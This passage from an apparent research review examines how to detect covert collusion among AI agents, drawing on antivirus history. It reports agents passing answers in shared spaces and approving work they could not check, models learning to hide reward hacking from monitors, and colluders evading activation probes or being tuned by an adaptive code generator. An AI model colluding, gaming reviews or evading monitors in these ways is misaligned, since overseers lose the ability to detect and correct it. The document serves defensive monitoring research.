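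A semantic signature for malware describes an effect, such as stealing passwords, that a scanner can look for in one program. A semantic signature for collusion would usually have to describe a relation between agents, such as one agent's bets depending on another's remarks. The fourth premise for borrowing antivirus methods was that the defender can recognize the harm once it is no longer hidden. For collusion, the defender must recognize the relation and distinguish it from teamwork the operator wanted. A monitor can look for the relation in the agents' actions or in their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

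### What a group gains

*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures collusion by its results. It studies teams of agents with one shared goal, such as transferring hospital patients, dividing up software work or scheduling meetings. Each task has a formula for the team's score, which also gives each agent credit for its part. An auditor can therefore calculate what would have happened if one agent had chosen differently, without running the agents again.

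The main quantity is regret, the gap between the best available result and the actual one:

team's regret = best possible team score − actual team score

agent's regret = most credit it could have earned by changing only its own choice − credit it earned

coalition advantage = other agents' average regret − suspected group's average regret

Suppose four agents divide up some jobs, and the auditor suspects A and B. Their regrets are 0 and 1, while those of C and D are 3 and 5. The coalition advantage is the difference between the two pairs' average regrets, 4 − 0.5 = 3.5, so A and B chose much better for themselves than C and D did, perhaps because they misled C and D about the jobs. But if A and B take all the good jobs, C and D may have no better choice left, in which case their regret is zero and so is the advantage. The auditor could still notice a loss in the team's score, if there is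 one.

Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents in each team a private channel and compared these teams with one that had only a public channel. GPT-5.4 read the conversations and rated them for collusion from 0 to 5. When the pair had instructions to maximize their own combined reward, their advantage rose in 15 of the 19 models tested, and the rating rose by at least one point in 15. When the pair had only ordinary cooperative instructions, their advantage rose in 11 models, but the rating rose by that much in only two.

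The researchers interpret the second result as collusion that mostly stayed hidden from a reader of the conversations, but the evidence for that is thin. If the private channel had no effect, chance would still raise the advantage in 11 or more of the 19 models about a third of the time. A private channel also lets two agents coordinate better for innocent reasons, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate this from the effect of secrecy. In one private message, for example, an agent with cooperative instructions says which job it is taking and suggests that its partner pick another, to avoid duplicating work.

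The result with explicit instructions is much stronger, since chance would produce 15 or more increases only about 1% of the time. But the agents' actions often didn't match their conversations. Some agents planned to collude and then acted normally, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". In the hospital task, other groups had instructions to help themselves without lowering the team's score. Groups that included the agent in charge of shared resources generally succeeded, so an auditor who checked only the team's score would have seen nothing wrong.

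These measurements also require the auditor to know which agents to suspect. Ten agents can form 2¹⁰ − 10 − 1 = 1,013 groups of two or more. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate, run on every group, would flag about ten of them even if every agent were honest.

### Shuffling the names

Many real tasks have no formula for the right result. A monitor can instead estimate how likely the pattern in the records would be if it made no difference which agent did what.

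Suppose two suppliers' agents, A and B, bid for six contracts and win them in the order ABABAB. The winner changes five times, the most possible. To judge how surprising this is, the monitor shuffles the names. With three wins each, there are 20 possible orders:

| Changes of winner | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of orders | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 |

Two of the 20 orders, ABABAB and BABABA, have five changes, so perfect alternation would occur by chance 10% of the time and is weak evidence. With ten contracts split evenly, only two of the 252 orders alternate perfectly, or 0.8%. For longer records, the monitor can try a few thousand random shuffles instead of listing every order.

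The test can show that the order is unlikely to be random, but it can't show why. The agents may have agreed to take turns, or a supplier that has just won a contract may be too busy to bid low for the next one.

Shuffling tests are also easy to get wrong. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) applied one to the German wiki that OpenAI's agents had used as a message board. The test took pairs of edits made close together on the same page, counted how many came from two different agents, and compared this count with the counts after shuffling the agents' names. The first result looked like strong evidence of coordination, with a probability of about 0.0005 under chance. But the program had discarded every pair made by a single agent before shuffling. All 2,286,667 remaining pairs came from different agents, so no shuffle could give a higher count. In the contract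 example, this is like keeping only the contracts where the winner changed and then finding that the winner always changed.

The corrected test gave the opposite result, with edits close together coming from the same agent more often than chance would explain. Yet the agents were openly passing answers to one another, and Murtuza found the language of such messages in 4,320 edits, about 32% of the total. An agent can produce this clustering by posting several times in a row, whatever its posts are for. The test worked correctly but measured a relation that didn't reflect how these agents coordinated.

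For the blackjack games, Rose and colleagues calculated a more telling measure, the correlation between each player's bets and the card count, where 0 means no consistent relation and 1 a perfect one. The average was 0.42 for the partners receiving signals and slightly below zero for the counters and the honest players. In single games, the partners' correlations ranged from −0.88 to 0.95, because each game had only eight hands and some pairs used their codes badly. A monitor would therefore need to watch the same players over many games. It would also have to rule out the possibility that a player was counting cards alone, since that player's bets would follow the count without any signal.

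Om Tailor's *Audit the Whisper* (2025) pools evidence over repeated runs. According to Mohsin and Rahman's *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026), it combines text-based tests on fixed groups of agents into one test that is updated as runs accumulate. It needs no access to the models' internal states. Because the groups have to stay the same, it suits suppliers that meet in every auction better than agents that a company creates for one task and then shuts down.

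### Coordination without collusion

Honest agents can also be statistically dependent on one another, even when they never communicate. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten agents play a guessing game. Each agent picked a number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't see one another's guesses and learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

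Riedl shuffled the agents' identities to test whether particular agents had settled into particular roles, and separately shifted each agent's guesses in time, which preserved the agent's own pattern but broke any alignment with the others. In groups with only the basic instructions, two agents' current guesses together contained information about their next guesses that neither contained alone. When Riedl gave each agent a personality and told it to think about what the others might do, the agents took on stable, complementary roles that served the group's goal. A monitor that treated statistical dependence as collusion would have flagged these groups even though they were doing their assigned task.

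Rose and colleagues therefore define collusion more narrowly. The members of the group must have communicated, directly or indirectly, and all of them must take an action that the operator or another outside party considers harmful. Ideally, the monitor would also show that the recipient of a message would have acted differently without it. The researchers dropped this requirement because testing it means rerunning the agents with the message removed. A monitor that can replay messages could still meet it.

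Rose and colleagues would call it collusion if the two printer sellers kept the price at $90 through a private code, but not if each had worked out alone that a price cut wouldn't be profitable. Customers pay $90 either way, so an operator that cares about the price can act in both cases without proving that a message existed. To punish a secret agreement, it would also need evidence of the message.

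Reading every message may not be enough to detect collusion. *Who Else Is In?* (2026) tested whether agents could find willing partners through clues in an ordinary public discussion. They could, sometimes without being told to signal, and monitors that could read the whole conversation missed many of these exchanges. The clues were enough for agents looking for a partner but not for a monitor that had to be confident before intervening.

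The fourth premise is therefore weaker for collusion than for malware. Almost no user wants a program that steals passwords, whereas agents normally divide up work, share information and take turns. A monitor can describe the harmful versions of these behaviors only if the operator has specified what the agents may arrange among themselves or which results are unacceptable.

### Combining activation probes

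Activations are another kind of evidence because they may reflect information that an agent leaves out of its messages. Rose and colleagues applied an activation probe, a small classifier trained on activations, to each agent and combined the results for the group.

The researchers trained the probes on 50 simulated committee decisions, in areas from medicine to cybersecurity. Each committee had four agents. In one version of each decision, two of the agents had secret instructions to push the worse option and a private channel for planning. In the other, all four were honest. The researchers kept only the 36 collusion runs in which both colluders voted as instructed and their messages showed coordination.

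The training finds a direction, d, that best separates colluders' activations from honest agents'. If z is an agent's activations, adjusted to a common scale, its score is

s = z · d,

which means multiplying each number in z by the matching number in d and adding up the results. Real models have thousands of these numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If d = (0.8, −0.6), an agent with z = (1.5, −0.5) scores 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5, while one with z = (−0.5, 0.5) scores −0.4 − 0.3 = −0.7. The first looks more like a colluder.

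Suppose the four agents in one committee score 2.1, 1.9, 0.2 and 0.0, while those in another score 2.1, 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8 because the subject itself raises everyone's score. The average of the top two scores minus the average of the bottom two is 1.9 in the first committee and 0.2 in the second, so this difference shows when a pair scores well above the rest. The highest score doesn't show this, because it is 2.1 in both committees.

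Rose and colleagues tried five methods of combining the agents' data. They trained the methods on the committees, then applied them unchanged to 20 blackjack games with collusion and 20 without. Each colluding pair invented its own code, such as talking about the weather or varying how much it said. The table gives the AUROC for four models.

| Method | What it uses | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B | DeepSeek 32B | GPT-OSS 20B |
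|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | Highest score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Deception Split | Top two scores minus the other two | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| Asymmetry Probe | Average and spread of the scores | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Sorted Concatenation | All activations, most suspicious agent first | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Activation Alignment | Similarity between agents' activations | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.99 |

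The best method reached 0.99 or 1.00 on every model, but it wasn't always the same method. A defender has to choose one before knowing which will work, and Deception Split did worse than guessing on GPT-OSS. Deception Split also assumes that exactly two of the four agents are colluding.

The test was also small, and its 20 honest games are too few to measure a low false-alarm rate. The benchmark, NARCBench, includes six other kinds of task, such as reviewing code and covering a news story. On those, the best method for Llama caught only 38% of collusion at a 1% false-alarm rate.

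The researchers compared the probes with language models that read only the table talk. This table shows how many games each reader flagged.

| Reader and what it knew | Colluding games flagged | Honest games flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, told to watch for anything suspicious | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, told the same | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, told about card counting | 19 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
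| Claude Sonnet 5, given examples of colluding committees | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, told about card counting and given examples with other codes | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The last row shows that the text contained enough evidence, at least for a strong reader that knew what to look for. The probes' advantage is that they worked on blackjack after seeing only committee decisions. Claude caught 11 of the 20 when given examples from the same committees.

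### Collusion that nobody asked for

The agents in NARCBench collude because they are prompted to. To test the probes on collusion that emerges without instructions, Rose and colleagues used a task designed by Shi and colleagues (2026). Two agents review each other's work over ten rounds, but a fault limits the length of their messages, so neither can send enough of its work for the other to check. An honest agent should refuse to approve work it can't check. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent approved such work anyway.

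An agent mentioned the coordination in only two of those 229 rounds, when explaining its decision or reflecting on it afterward. The probes, still trained on committees, did much worse than in the card game. Three of the five methods had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.51, about the same as guessing. Activation Alignment reached 0.64 and Sorted Concatenation 0.73.

Flaws in the probes may not fully explain the low scores. Rose and colleagues say it isn't clear whether the agents colluded deliberately or just used poor judgment. If some of the 229 rounds were honest mistakes, even a perfect collusion detector would score badly on them. The same doubt applies to the figure of two in 229, because an agent that made a mistake would have had no coordination to mention.

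Mohsin and Rahman tested their own probe on the episodes that Shi and colleagues released, and it also did no better than guessing. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.89, because the agents in those episodes had discussed the collusion openly. Emergent collusion can evidently vary a lot in how much it shows up in the text, even when the task is similar.

Rose and colleagues also tried to reproduce something like the OpenAI message board, with a note asking other agents for help. In 1,152 runs with four agents each, only four agents posted a solution. The AUROCs ranged from 0.55 to 0.74, but four positive cases are far too few to support a conclusion.

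### The instruction or the decision

In November 2026, Mohsin and Rahman raised a more basic objection. In the published tests of these probes, every colluder was instructed to collude and no honest agent was. A probe could therefore score perfectly by detecting the instruction, even if it could not detect whether the agent acted on it.

Rose and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They varied the wording of the instructions and kept them out of the final prompt, which was identical for all four agents. They also trained a probe to separate two random groups of honest agents, and it failed, as it should. But neither group had received an instruction to collude, so this check couldn't show whether the main probe was detecting such an instruction.

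Mohsin and Rahman built a benchmark to find out, starting from the same 50 committee scenarios. Three to eight copies of Qwen3-14B discussed a decision for four rounds and then voted. At least one agent, but never all of them, had secret instructions to push the worse option. The crucial addition was a group of refusers, which received the same instructions and invitation to a private channel, plus a sentence saying that they had decided not to take part.

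A probe trained with the NARCBench method could not tell colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). A second published detector, AcMAS, flags agents whose internal state differs from normal. Its code wasn't public, so Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt it. Their version flagged 88% of the colluders, but also 85% of the refusers.

They then trained a stronger probe whose innocent examples included refusers and other honest agents. It separated colluders from refusers perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00, and caught 86% of collusion attempts before the vote at a 1% false-alarm rate. But it could have done this by detecting the instruction and the absence of the sentence about refusing. So the researchers ran the same messages through the model again, without the instruction or the private conversation in its context. The AUROC fell to 0.61. It fell less in three repetitions, to 0.75 on a code-review task and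 to 0.77 and 0.80 with two larger models.

Removing the instruction also gives the probe an input unlike anything in its training, which could by itself lower the score. Two other results support the same interpretation, though. The probe flagged 59% of the runs in which colluders received the instruction but never made a private deal or voted for the target, compared with 90% of the runs in which colluders acted and 5% of those with refusers. A version of the probe that monitored the discussion live usually raised the alarm in the same round the instruction arrived.

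Mohsin and Rahman found two other ways a test can make a detector look better than it is. One is to score a discussion after the vote. A rule that used no model and only checked whether anyone had voted for the colluders' option reached an AUROC of 0.990, because successful collusion produces such votes by definition. Before the vote, the rule detected nothing. Language models that read the discussion had an AUROC of 0.67 before the vote and 0.97 after it. NARCBench also scores its committee decisions after the vote.

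The other mistake is to conclude that a probe is better than text monitors at interpreting evidence of collusion when the text contains little such evidence. In 57% of the collusion attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. The researchers built the best detector they could from each agent's public position in every round, and it caught only 5% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. Much of the probe's lead therefore came from access to an instruction that the text monitors couldn't see.

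Mohsin and Rahman tested refusers only in committees and code review, so the critique doesn't establish why the probes did so well at blackjack. The blackjack colluders also had secret instructions that the honest players lacked, which may explain part of the near-perfect score. Testing refusers at blackjack would help to answer this.

### Free choices and trained-in goals

To look for the decision itself, Mohsin and Rahman instructed agents to collude but told them the choice was theirs. Of these agents, 1,802 joined and 560 refused. A probe trained to separate the two groups can't rely on the instruction, because every agent received it.

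They also tested agents that were not instructed to collude. They trained one copy of the model on the replies of colluders who had acted on their instructions, but removed the instructions from the training data. They trained a second copy on the replies of agents who had coordinated honestly. Both copies then received the same honest prompt in ten new scenarios. In a pilot, the first copy voted for the target 96% of the time and the second never did. The table compares the probe trained on instructed agents with the one trained on free choices.

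| Comparison (AUROC) | Trained on instructed agents | Trained on free choices |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders and refusers, instruction present | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Colluders and refusers, instruction removed | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Agents who chose to join and agents who chose to refuse | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Collusive goal in the weights and honest training | 0.995 | 0.93 |

The 0.73 is evidence that the activations contain information about the decision as well as the instruction. But the free-choice probe was a weak alarm. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 19% of attempts, or 45% when its training also included more kinds of honest agents. Training it on more agents who had joined didn't help. Most of its worst false alarms were honest agents who had agreed on something in private, so it too had trouble distinguishing collusion from cooperation.

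The other probe must detect more than an instruction, since it scored 0.995 on these agents, which had none. It scored 0.991 on messages the agents wrote before any of them had argued for the target in public. But a high AUROC again didn't make a usable alarm. At the threshold set on the earlier committees, this probe flagged every group with the trained-in goal, but also 21% of the honestly trained groups and 28% of those using the original model. The free-choice probe raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the groups with the trained-in goal.

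The probe may also have picked up some other trace of the colluders' replies, such as tone, since the honest copy had trained on replies that sounded different. The goal still came from examples of instructed collusion, so the experiment doesn't show that a probe would recognize collusion that a model developed by itself.

Mohsin and Rahman interpret the probes as mostly detecting an active collusive goal that the agent hasn't refused, whether the goal came from a prompt or from training. An intervention partly supports this. When they erased the probe's direction from colluding agents' activations while the agents were writing, collusion succeeded 26% of the time instead of 41%. Erasing a random direction made no such difference. Adding the probe's direction to the activations of agents that refused to collude didn't make them collude, so the direction matters to collusion but isn't enough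 to cause it.

The critique leaves probes with a narrower use. A monitor that can read an agent's prompt doesn't need a probe to find an instruction to collude. A probe could help when the monitor can't see the instruction, for example because an attacker slipped it into a web page the agent read, or when the goal is in the weights. The defender would have to reset the probe's threshold using honest agents from the new setting, and treat an alarm as a reason to investigate rather than as proof that the agent chose to collude. The probe also catches a smaller share of colluders when they have been told about it.

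### Who can see the activations

Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* notes that developers can access their own models' activations, as can anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose weights are available to download. A company can therefore probe a team of agents it runs on such a model. A company that rents a closed model would need the provider to run the probes.

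The group methods need activations from every agent, which is a problem when the agents belong to different companies. If one printer seller uses a closed model from one provider and the other uses a model from another provider, neither provider can compare the two agents by itself. Activations from different models also don't share a common scale. Rose and colleagues applied a probe trained on one model to another, but they had to cut the longer list of activations to fit and called the result exploratory.

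The marketplace doesn't have either agent's activations, but it can use its records of prices and messages to run a shuffling test and the kind of audit that Ghanem designed for competing bidders. It can check whether one seller's prices follow the other's messages more closely than chance or shared costs would explain.

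## How evaders and detectors adapt to each other

An adaptive opponent finds out how a detector works, or at least what it catches, and changes its disguise in response. Most of the detection rates reported so far come from tests without such an opponent. The malware normalizer, for example, got its perfect scores on disguises it was built to undo.

Suppose each new disguise has a one-in-ten chance of getting past a detector. Recall is 90% against opponents that use the first disguise they think of. An opponent that can test disguises on its own copy of the detector needs ten attempts on average to find one that works. It then uses only that one, and recall falls to zero until the defender notices. So how much protection 90% recall provides depends on how easily the opponent can test and how quickly the defender can respond. Malware writers can test easily, because anyone can buy a scanner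 and run it at home.

### Engines that stay on the server

Once scanners had emulators, malware writers turned to packers. Stepan attributes this partly to skill. By 2006 most new malware was written in high-level languages, in which a polymorphic engine is very hard to write but a compression routine is easy. Emulation was often too slow for packed files, so most products had a separate unpacking routine for each packer. Trying every routine on every file would also have been too slow, so the scanner first searched for a piece of code typical of each packer. If a malware writer changed that piece, the scanner didn't try to unpack the file. The source code of several packers was on the internet, and 10 to 15 modified versions appeared each month.

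Researchers who captured a polymorphic virus also had its mutation engine, and could use it to generate as many variants as they needed for testing. With server-side mutation, the attacker keeps the engine on a server that periodically gives out a new version of the malware, so researchers can no longer generate variants from the copy on a victim's computer.

The Storm worm, which spread by email from late 2006, was the best-known example. Mathur and Kapoor (2007), in *Exploring the evolutionary patterns of Tibs-packed executables*, monitored thousands of internet addresses that hosted Storm and other malware made with the same packer, Tibs. The servers produced a new file about every 15 minutes. The changes came at three speeds:

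| Change | How often | What it defeats |
|---|---|---|
| New encryption key | A couple of times an hour | Signatures taken from the encrypted body |
| Rewritten decryptor | Every couple of days | Signatures taken from the decryptor |
| New decryption method | Every week to more than a month | Routines written to decrypt the body directly |

The malware's writers could change the code under the encryption whenever they liked, whereas the body of an ordinary polymorphic virus stays the same. Mathur and Kapoor tested 26 scanners on 60 samples collected over about a month, scanning each one as soon as they downloaded it. No scanner identified every sample accurately. General rules about a file's structure caught more samples than exact signatures did, but such rules can also flag clean files.

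Mathur and Kapoor couldn't tell how much of this process was automatic. They suspected that people occasionally stepped in, and argued that a signature should at least catch everything the engine produces between interventions. A language model makes that standard harder to meet because it can do rewriting that once needed a programmer. An attacker could then make the slower changes in the table as often as the fast ones. This would most weaken defenses that have to keep up with changes in the code.

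### Judging a file by where it appears

Antivirus companies were already struggling to keep up in 2008, when Symantec released nearly 1.8 million signatures. Ramzan, Seshadri and Nachenberg's *Reputation-based Security* describes a change from a few threats that each reached thousands or millions of users to millions of threats that each reached very few. Their presentation of the same name reports that the average variant of a program called Vundo reached 18 Symantec users, and the average variant of Harakit reached 1.6. Once Symantec had received a Harakit variant from one user, a new signature could protect, on average, less than one other user.

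But a company with software on millions of computers also knows which files are on which machines. It can use this to estimate a file's reputation without examining the code. Chau, Nachenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Polonium*, describe Symantec's system, which covered 48 million machines and 903 million files. It works in four steps:

1. Give each machine a reputation score based on how its owner uses it.
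2. Give each file a starting probability of being good. This is 99% for files that experts have confirmed as good, 1% for those they have confirmed as bad, and higher for widespread unknown files than for rare ones.
3. Raise the probability for files on machines with good reputations and lower it for files on machines with bad ones.
4. Use the new file scores to update the machines' reputations, and repeat.

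One machine makes very little difference. Polonium gives a link between a good file and a good machine a weight of 0.501, and a link between a bad file and a good machine 0.499. A machine that is certainly good therefore multiplies the odds that a file is good by

0.501 ÷ 0.499 ≈ 1.004.

Four such machines raise the odds by less than 2%, but 1,000 of them raise the odds about 55-fold.

At a 1% false-alarm rate, Polonium detected 87.1% of malware among files found on at least four machines, and 93.9% among files on at least 32. For files on two or three machines it detected only 48%, which Chau and colleagues considered too low to be usable. The reported results don't cover files that appeared on a single machine, which made up about 850 million of the 903 million files. Malware that changes for every victim falls into that group. Symantec's experts also checked a sample of files that users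 were encountering, and found that Polonium had still raised the detection rate of the company's other methods by 10 percentage points.

Other companies and researchers had similar results. In *CAMP*, Abu Rajab, Ballard and colleagues (2013) tested Google's system on 200 million browser users. It detected about 5 million malware downloads a month with close to 99% accuracy. *Guilt by Association* describes Aesop, which judges a file by the other files that usually appear alongside it. Aesop detected 99.6% of malware at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%.

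### Mutation as evidence

Reputation checks make it harder for malware writers to evade signatures. If they send everyone the same file, one signature stops it, but if they change the file for each victim, each victim has a program that nobody else has, which is itself suspicious.

Uniqueness is a weaker reason to suspect a file than it sounds, because harmless files are often unique too. Herley, Stokes and colleagues (2011) collected reports from 20.7 million machines and found that over half of all files had appeared on only one machine. In *Large-Scale Identification of Malicious Singleton Files*, Li, Roundy and colleagues studied later data from 100 million computers, where harmless single-machine files outnumbered malicious ones by 80 to 1. Harmless files can be unique because some software compiles itself on the user's computer or writes a license key into its own files, or because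 a download was interrupted.

In 2015, 86% of known malware files had appeared on only one machine, but so had about 89% of all files. A defender therefore learns almost nothing about whether a file is malicious by finding that it is unique, but learns more if the machine rarely has unique files. Nearly 40% of machines had few or no unique files, while a small minority, such as those with programming tools, had most of them.

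Li and colleagues built a detector that first estimates, from a machine's other software, whether harmless unique files are likely there. It then sets aside files that closely resemble known harmless ones, more readily on machines where harmless unique files are common, and passes the rest to a classifier. The classifier caught 92% of the remaining malicious files at a 1.4% false-alarm rate. In a collection of 200,000 malicious and 16 million harmless files, those rates would give more false alarms (224,000) than correct detections (184,000).

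The classifier never unpacked the files. Packing hid the malware's code, but the packing tools left traces, and malware writers and legitimate companies mostly used different tools. The Storm worm's creators also left a trace when they changed how it communicated. *Malware storms* (Bureau and Lee, 2007) describes monitoring the worm for more than four weeks through the file-sharing network that its copies used to find updates. In October 2007, the creators began encoding the worm's traffic with a shared key. After that, only infected machines answered the encoded messages, which made them easier to identify.

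### What carries over to messages

Nearly every ordinary message longer than a few words is unique, so rarity doesn't help detectors find coded messages. The useful clue in the incidents of summer 2026 was repetition, such as the "zz" that agents put at the start of their messages. Looking for disguise doesn't help much either, because a coded message can look like ordinary text, whereas a packed program looks different from most legitimate software.

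Reputation could work for agents that keep the same identity for a long time, as the two printer sellers would. An agent that a company creates for one task has no history, so it would have to count as unknown, like a file found on only one machine.

Pooling weak evidence from many places is more promising. Kazdagli (2018) describes Centurion, a detector that looked for related downloads across 5 million machines. It raised about 110,000 false alarms, compared with about 1 million for a detector that judged each machine separately, and detected about 2.5 times as much malware. Another of Kazdagli's detectors recognized an attack through a popular website when only about 100 of 100,000 machines were infected.

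For agents, the monitor would pool evidence from repeated exchanges. Suppose one printer seller's price follows some feature of the other's messages, such as the first letter, 60% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Ten exchanges would typically show six matches instead of five, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance. With about 320 exchanges, the monitor could detect this pair 90% of the time at a 1% false-alarm rate.

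If the right feature to test is unknown, the monitor also has to test many, which adds false alarms just as testing many groups of agents does. To keep the total false-alarm rate near 1% across 1,000 features, the monitor would need a rate of 1 in 100,000 for each, and around 760 exchanges to detect the pair just as reliably. If the sellers change their code every 50 exchanges, the monitor will never have enough exchanges in any one code. It would have to test for something that stays the same when the code changes, such as whether one seller's price depends in any way on the other's messages.

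### Agents that know about the monitor

A malware writer adapts by changing the program, whereas the simplest way for an agent to adapt is to behave more carefully once it learns that a monitor exists. Das and colleagues (2026) tested this by telling colluding agents that an activation probe was watching them. According to Rose and colleagues and to Mohsin and Rahman, the probe still ranked colluders above honest agents almost as well as before, so its AUROC barely changed, but it caught fewer colluders at a fixed threshold, in some cases far fewer.

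A small example shows how both can be true. Four colluders score 9, 8, 7 and 6, four honest agents score 5, 4, 3 and 2, and the monitor flags every score above 5.5. It catches all four colluders. A warning then lowers everyone's score by 2:

| | Colluders' scores | Honest agents' scores | AUROC | Caught at 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 9, 8, 7, 6 | 5, 4, 3, 2 | 1 | 4 of 4 |
| Everyone warned | 7, 6, 5, 4 | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 of 4 |
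| Only colluders' scores fall | 7, 6, 5, 4 | 5, 4, 3, 2 | 0.875 | 2 of 4 |

The monitor can catch all four colluders again by lowering its threshold to 3.5 if every agent's score falls. But if only the colluders' scores fall, any threshold that catches all four also flags an honest agent. Resetting the threshold therefore helps only to the extent that honest agents respond to the warning as the colluders do.

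Mohsin and Rahman repeated the test on their own benchmark. At a fixed threshold, recall fell from 87% to 71% when all the agents knew about the monitor, and to 55% when the colluders also had instructions to evade it. False alarms fell to almost zero. Most of the loss in recall came from a general drop in scores, and resetting the threshold recovered much of the lost recall. To reset the threshold in practice, a company would need recent scores from agents it knows are honest and that know as much about the monitor as the suspects do.

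The colluders in this test had one attempt, didn't know how the probe worked, and got no feedback on whether they had evaded it. Other agents may learn more about the system that checks them, as OpenAI's agents tried to do by studying a grading program together.

### Testing against an opponent that keeps changing

Ghanem proposed a stricter test in August 2026, for platforms such as the one where competing suppliers' agents bid for contracts. The detector combines five kinds of evidence:

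- whether one agent's output predicts outcomes over many runs
- whether the result changes when the agents' names are shuffled
- whether the wording differs from normal
- the timing of messages and actions
- the pattern of tool use

The opponent is a controller that invents codes for the colluding agents. Each round of the test has four steps:

1. The agents run the task using the current code.
2. The test measures how much information gets through and how suspicious the detector finds the records.
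3. The controller proposes several changes to the code.
4. It keeps the change that lowers the detector's score the most, as long as enough information still gets through.

Without the last condition, an opponent could beat any detector by sending nothing. The controller knows how the detector works but hasn't seen the innocent records used to set its threshold. This assumption is reasonable because an opponent can read a published method but not a company's private data.

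Ghanem summarizes the outcome using the detector's average AUROC over all the rounds and its half-life, the round at which its AUROC has fallen halfway from its starting value to 0.5. Suppose a detector starts at 0.90 and scores 0.85, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.65 in the next four rounds. Its average over those four rounds is about 0.74, and its half-life is three rounds because 0.70 is halfway between 0.90 and 0.5. Testing the detector only once, before the opponent adapted, would have given an AUROC of 0.90.

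Ghanem had not run this experiment when the paper appeared. All the figures in the paper's results tables are placeholders showing what results might look like, so they are not evidence of how well the detector works or how quickly it would fail.

The design also has gaps. Only the opponent changes from round to round, so the design measures how long a fixed detector lasts, not whether a defender who kept updating it could keep up. The controller also changes only the agents' instructions and never retrains the models. Ghanem expects opponents that spread a message over several sessions to be especially hard to catch, because a detector that starts afresh each session never collects enough evidence. The proposed remedies are to link an agent's records across sessions, which requires a stable identity, or to run a test that accumulates evidence across sessions.

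### Training against a monitor

Training can change a model much more than a warning can. A penalty for getting caught can teach a model to hide its cheating rather than stop, as with the codes that emerged from training.

Baker and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this adaptation with a monitor that read a model's written reasoning. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) cites the finding that including such a monitor in the reward can lead a model to cheat and hide it. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) reports that adding a reward for passing the monitor made reasoning more obscure in all three test settings. Cheating increased more slowly, but the model still learned to cheat and to hide it.

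In two of those settings, the reasoning became harder to monitor even when the reward depended only on the task. So a developer that keeps its monitor out of training still can't assume the monitor will stay as effective as it was at the start. The developer has to keep testing it on cases where the model's actions are known.

The monitors in these experiments read text. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* describes work on monitors that read activations, in which Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) found that training sometimes produced honest models and sometimes produced ones that evaded the monitor. The outcome depended on how strong the monitor was, how strong the training pressure was, and how closely training kept the model to its starting point. None of this work involved groups of colluding agents. Mohsin and Rahman built a probe for collusion but left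 testing it against agents trained to beat it for future work.

A developer that puts a detector into the training reward in effect gives the model practice at evading it, and may do so thousands of times. Antivirus companies never gave viruses such practice against their own scanners. But the developer controls when the practice stops. Once the model's weights are fixed, it can adapt only through what it reads and remembers, whereas malware writers can keep testing for as long as they like.

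### Training or audit

A developer with a good detector can use it in training to discourage collusion, or keep it for an audit to find out whether the finished model colludes. Using it in training may reduce collusion, but it also makes a clean audit result from that detector much less informative.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 finished models, 200 collude. The detector flags 80% of the colluding models and 1% of the honest ones, and the developers discard every model it flags. If they use the detector only for the audit, 40 colluding and 792 honest models pass, so 4.8% of the passing models collude.

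Suppose the developers had trained all the models against the detector before the audit. Half of the 200 colluding models become honest, and the other 100 learn to evade the detector completely. All 100 pass the audit, along with 891 honest models, so 10.1% of the models that pass collude. Training halves the number of colluding models but more than doubles their share of the models that the developers go on to use. To do as well as the audit alone, training would have to make about 76% of the colluding models honest. Training looks better if the detector is weak, or if the developers can't do without the models that fail.

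Developers can also train with one detector and audit with another. This works only if evading the first doesn't teach a model to evade the second, so the two should rely on different evidence. An audit could use TRACE, which *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* lists as an auditing method. TRACE measures how early a model could stop reasoning and still earn the reward, since a model that has found a shortcut may not need the rest of its reasoning. The audit detector also needs realistic training examples. The same paper cites evidence that monitors trained on cheating researchers prompted may miss cheating a model learned in training. Most collusion probes so far have likewise been trained on agents told to collude.

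Even a detector that never enters the reward can lose its value if developers keep revising a model until it passes. Suppose a colluding model has a 20% chance of passing each audit, and each revision changes how it hides its collusion without stopping it. After five attempts, the chance that it has passed at least once is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

An auditor therefore needs to know how many versions failed before the one that passed.

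## What no detector can guarantee

Computer scientists have proved that no program can detect every virus. Cryptographers have proved that two parties can hide messages in text so well that nobody can find them by reading it. When collusion is rare, a detector with good test scores can raise thousands of false alarms for every real case it finds. Better detectors can't remove the first two limits and can only reduce the third. But each limit rests on assumptions, and antivirus products worked for decades despite the first one.

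### A program that contradicts its detector

Tapiador notes in *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) that Cohen defines a virus as a program that spreads by infecting other programs, whether or not it does any damage.

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, imagined a procedure D that could examine any program and correctly report whether it was a virus. It would then be possible to write a program P that D gets wrong:

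1. P runs D on P itself.
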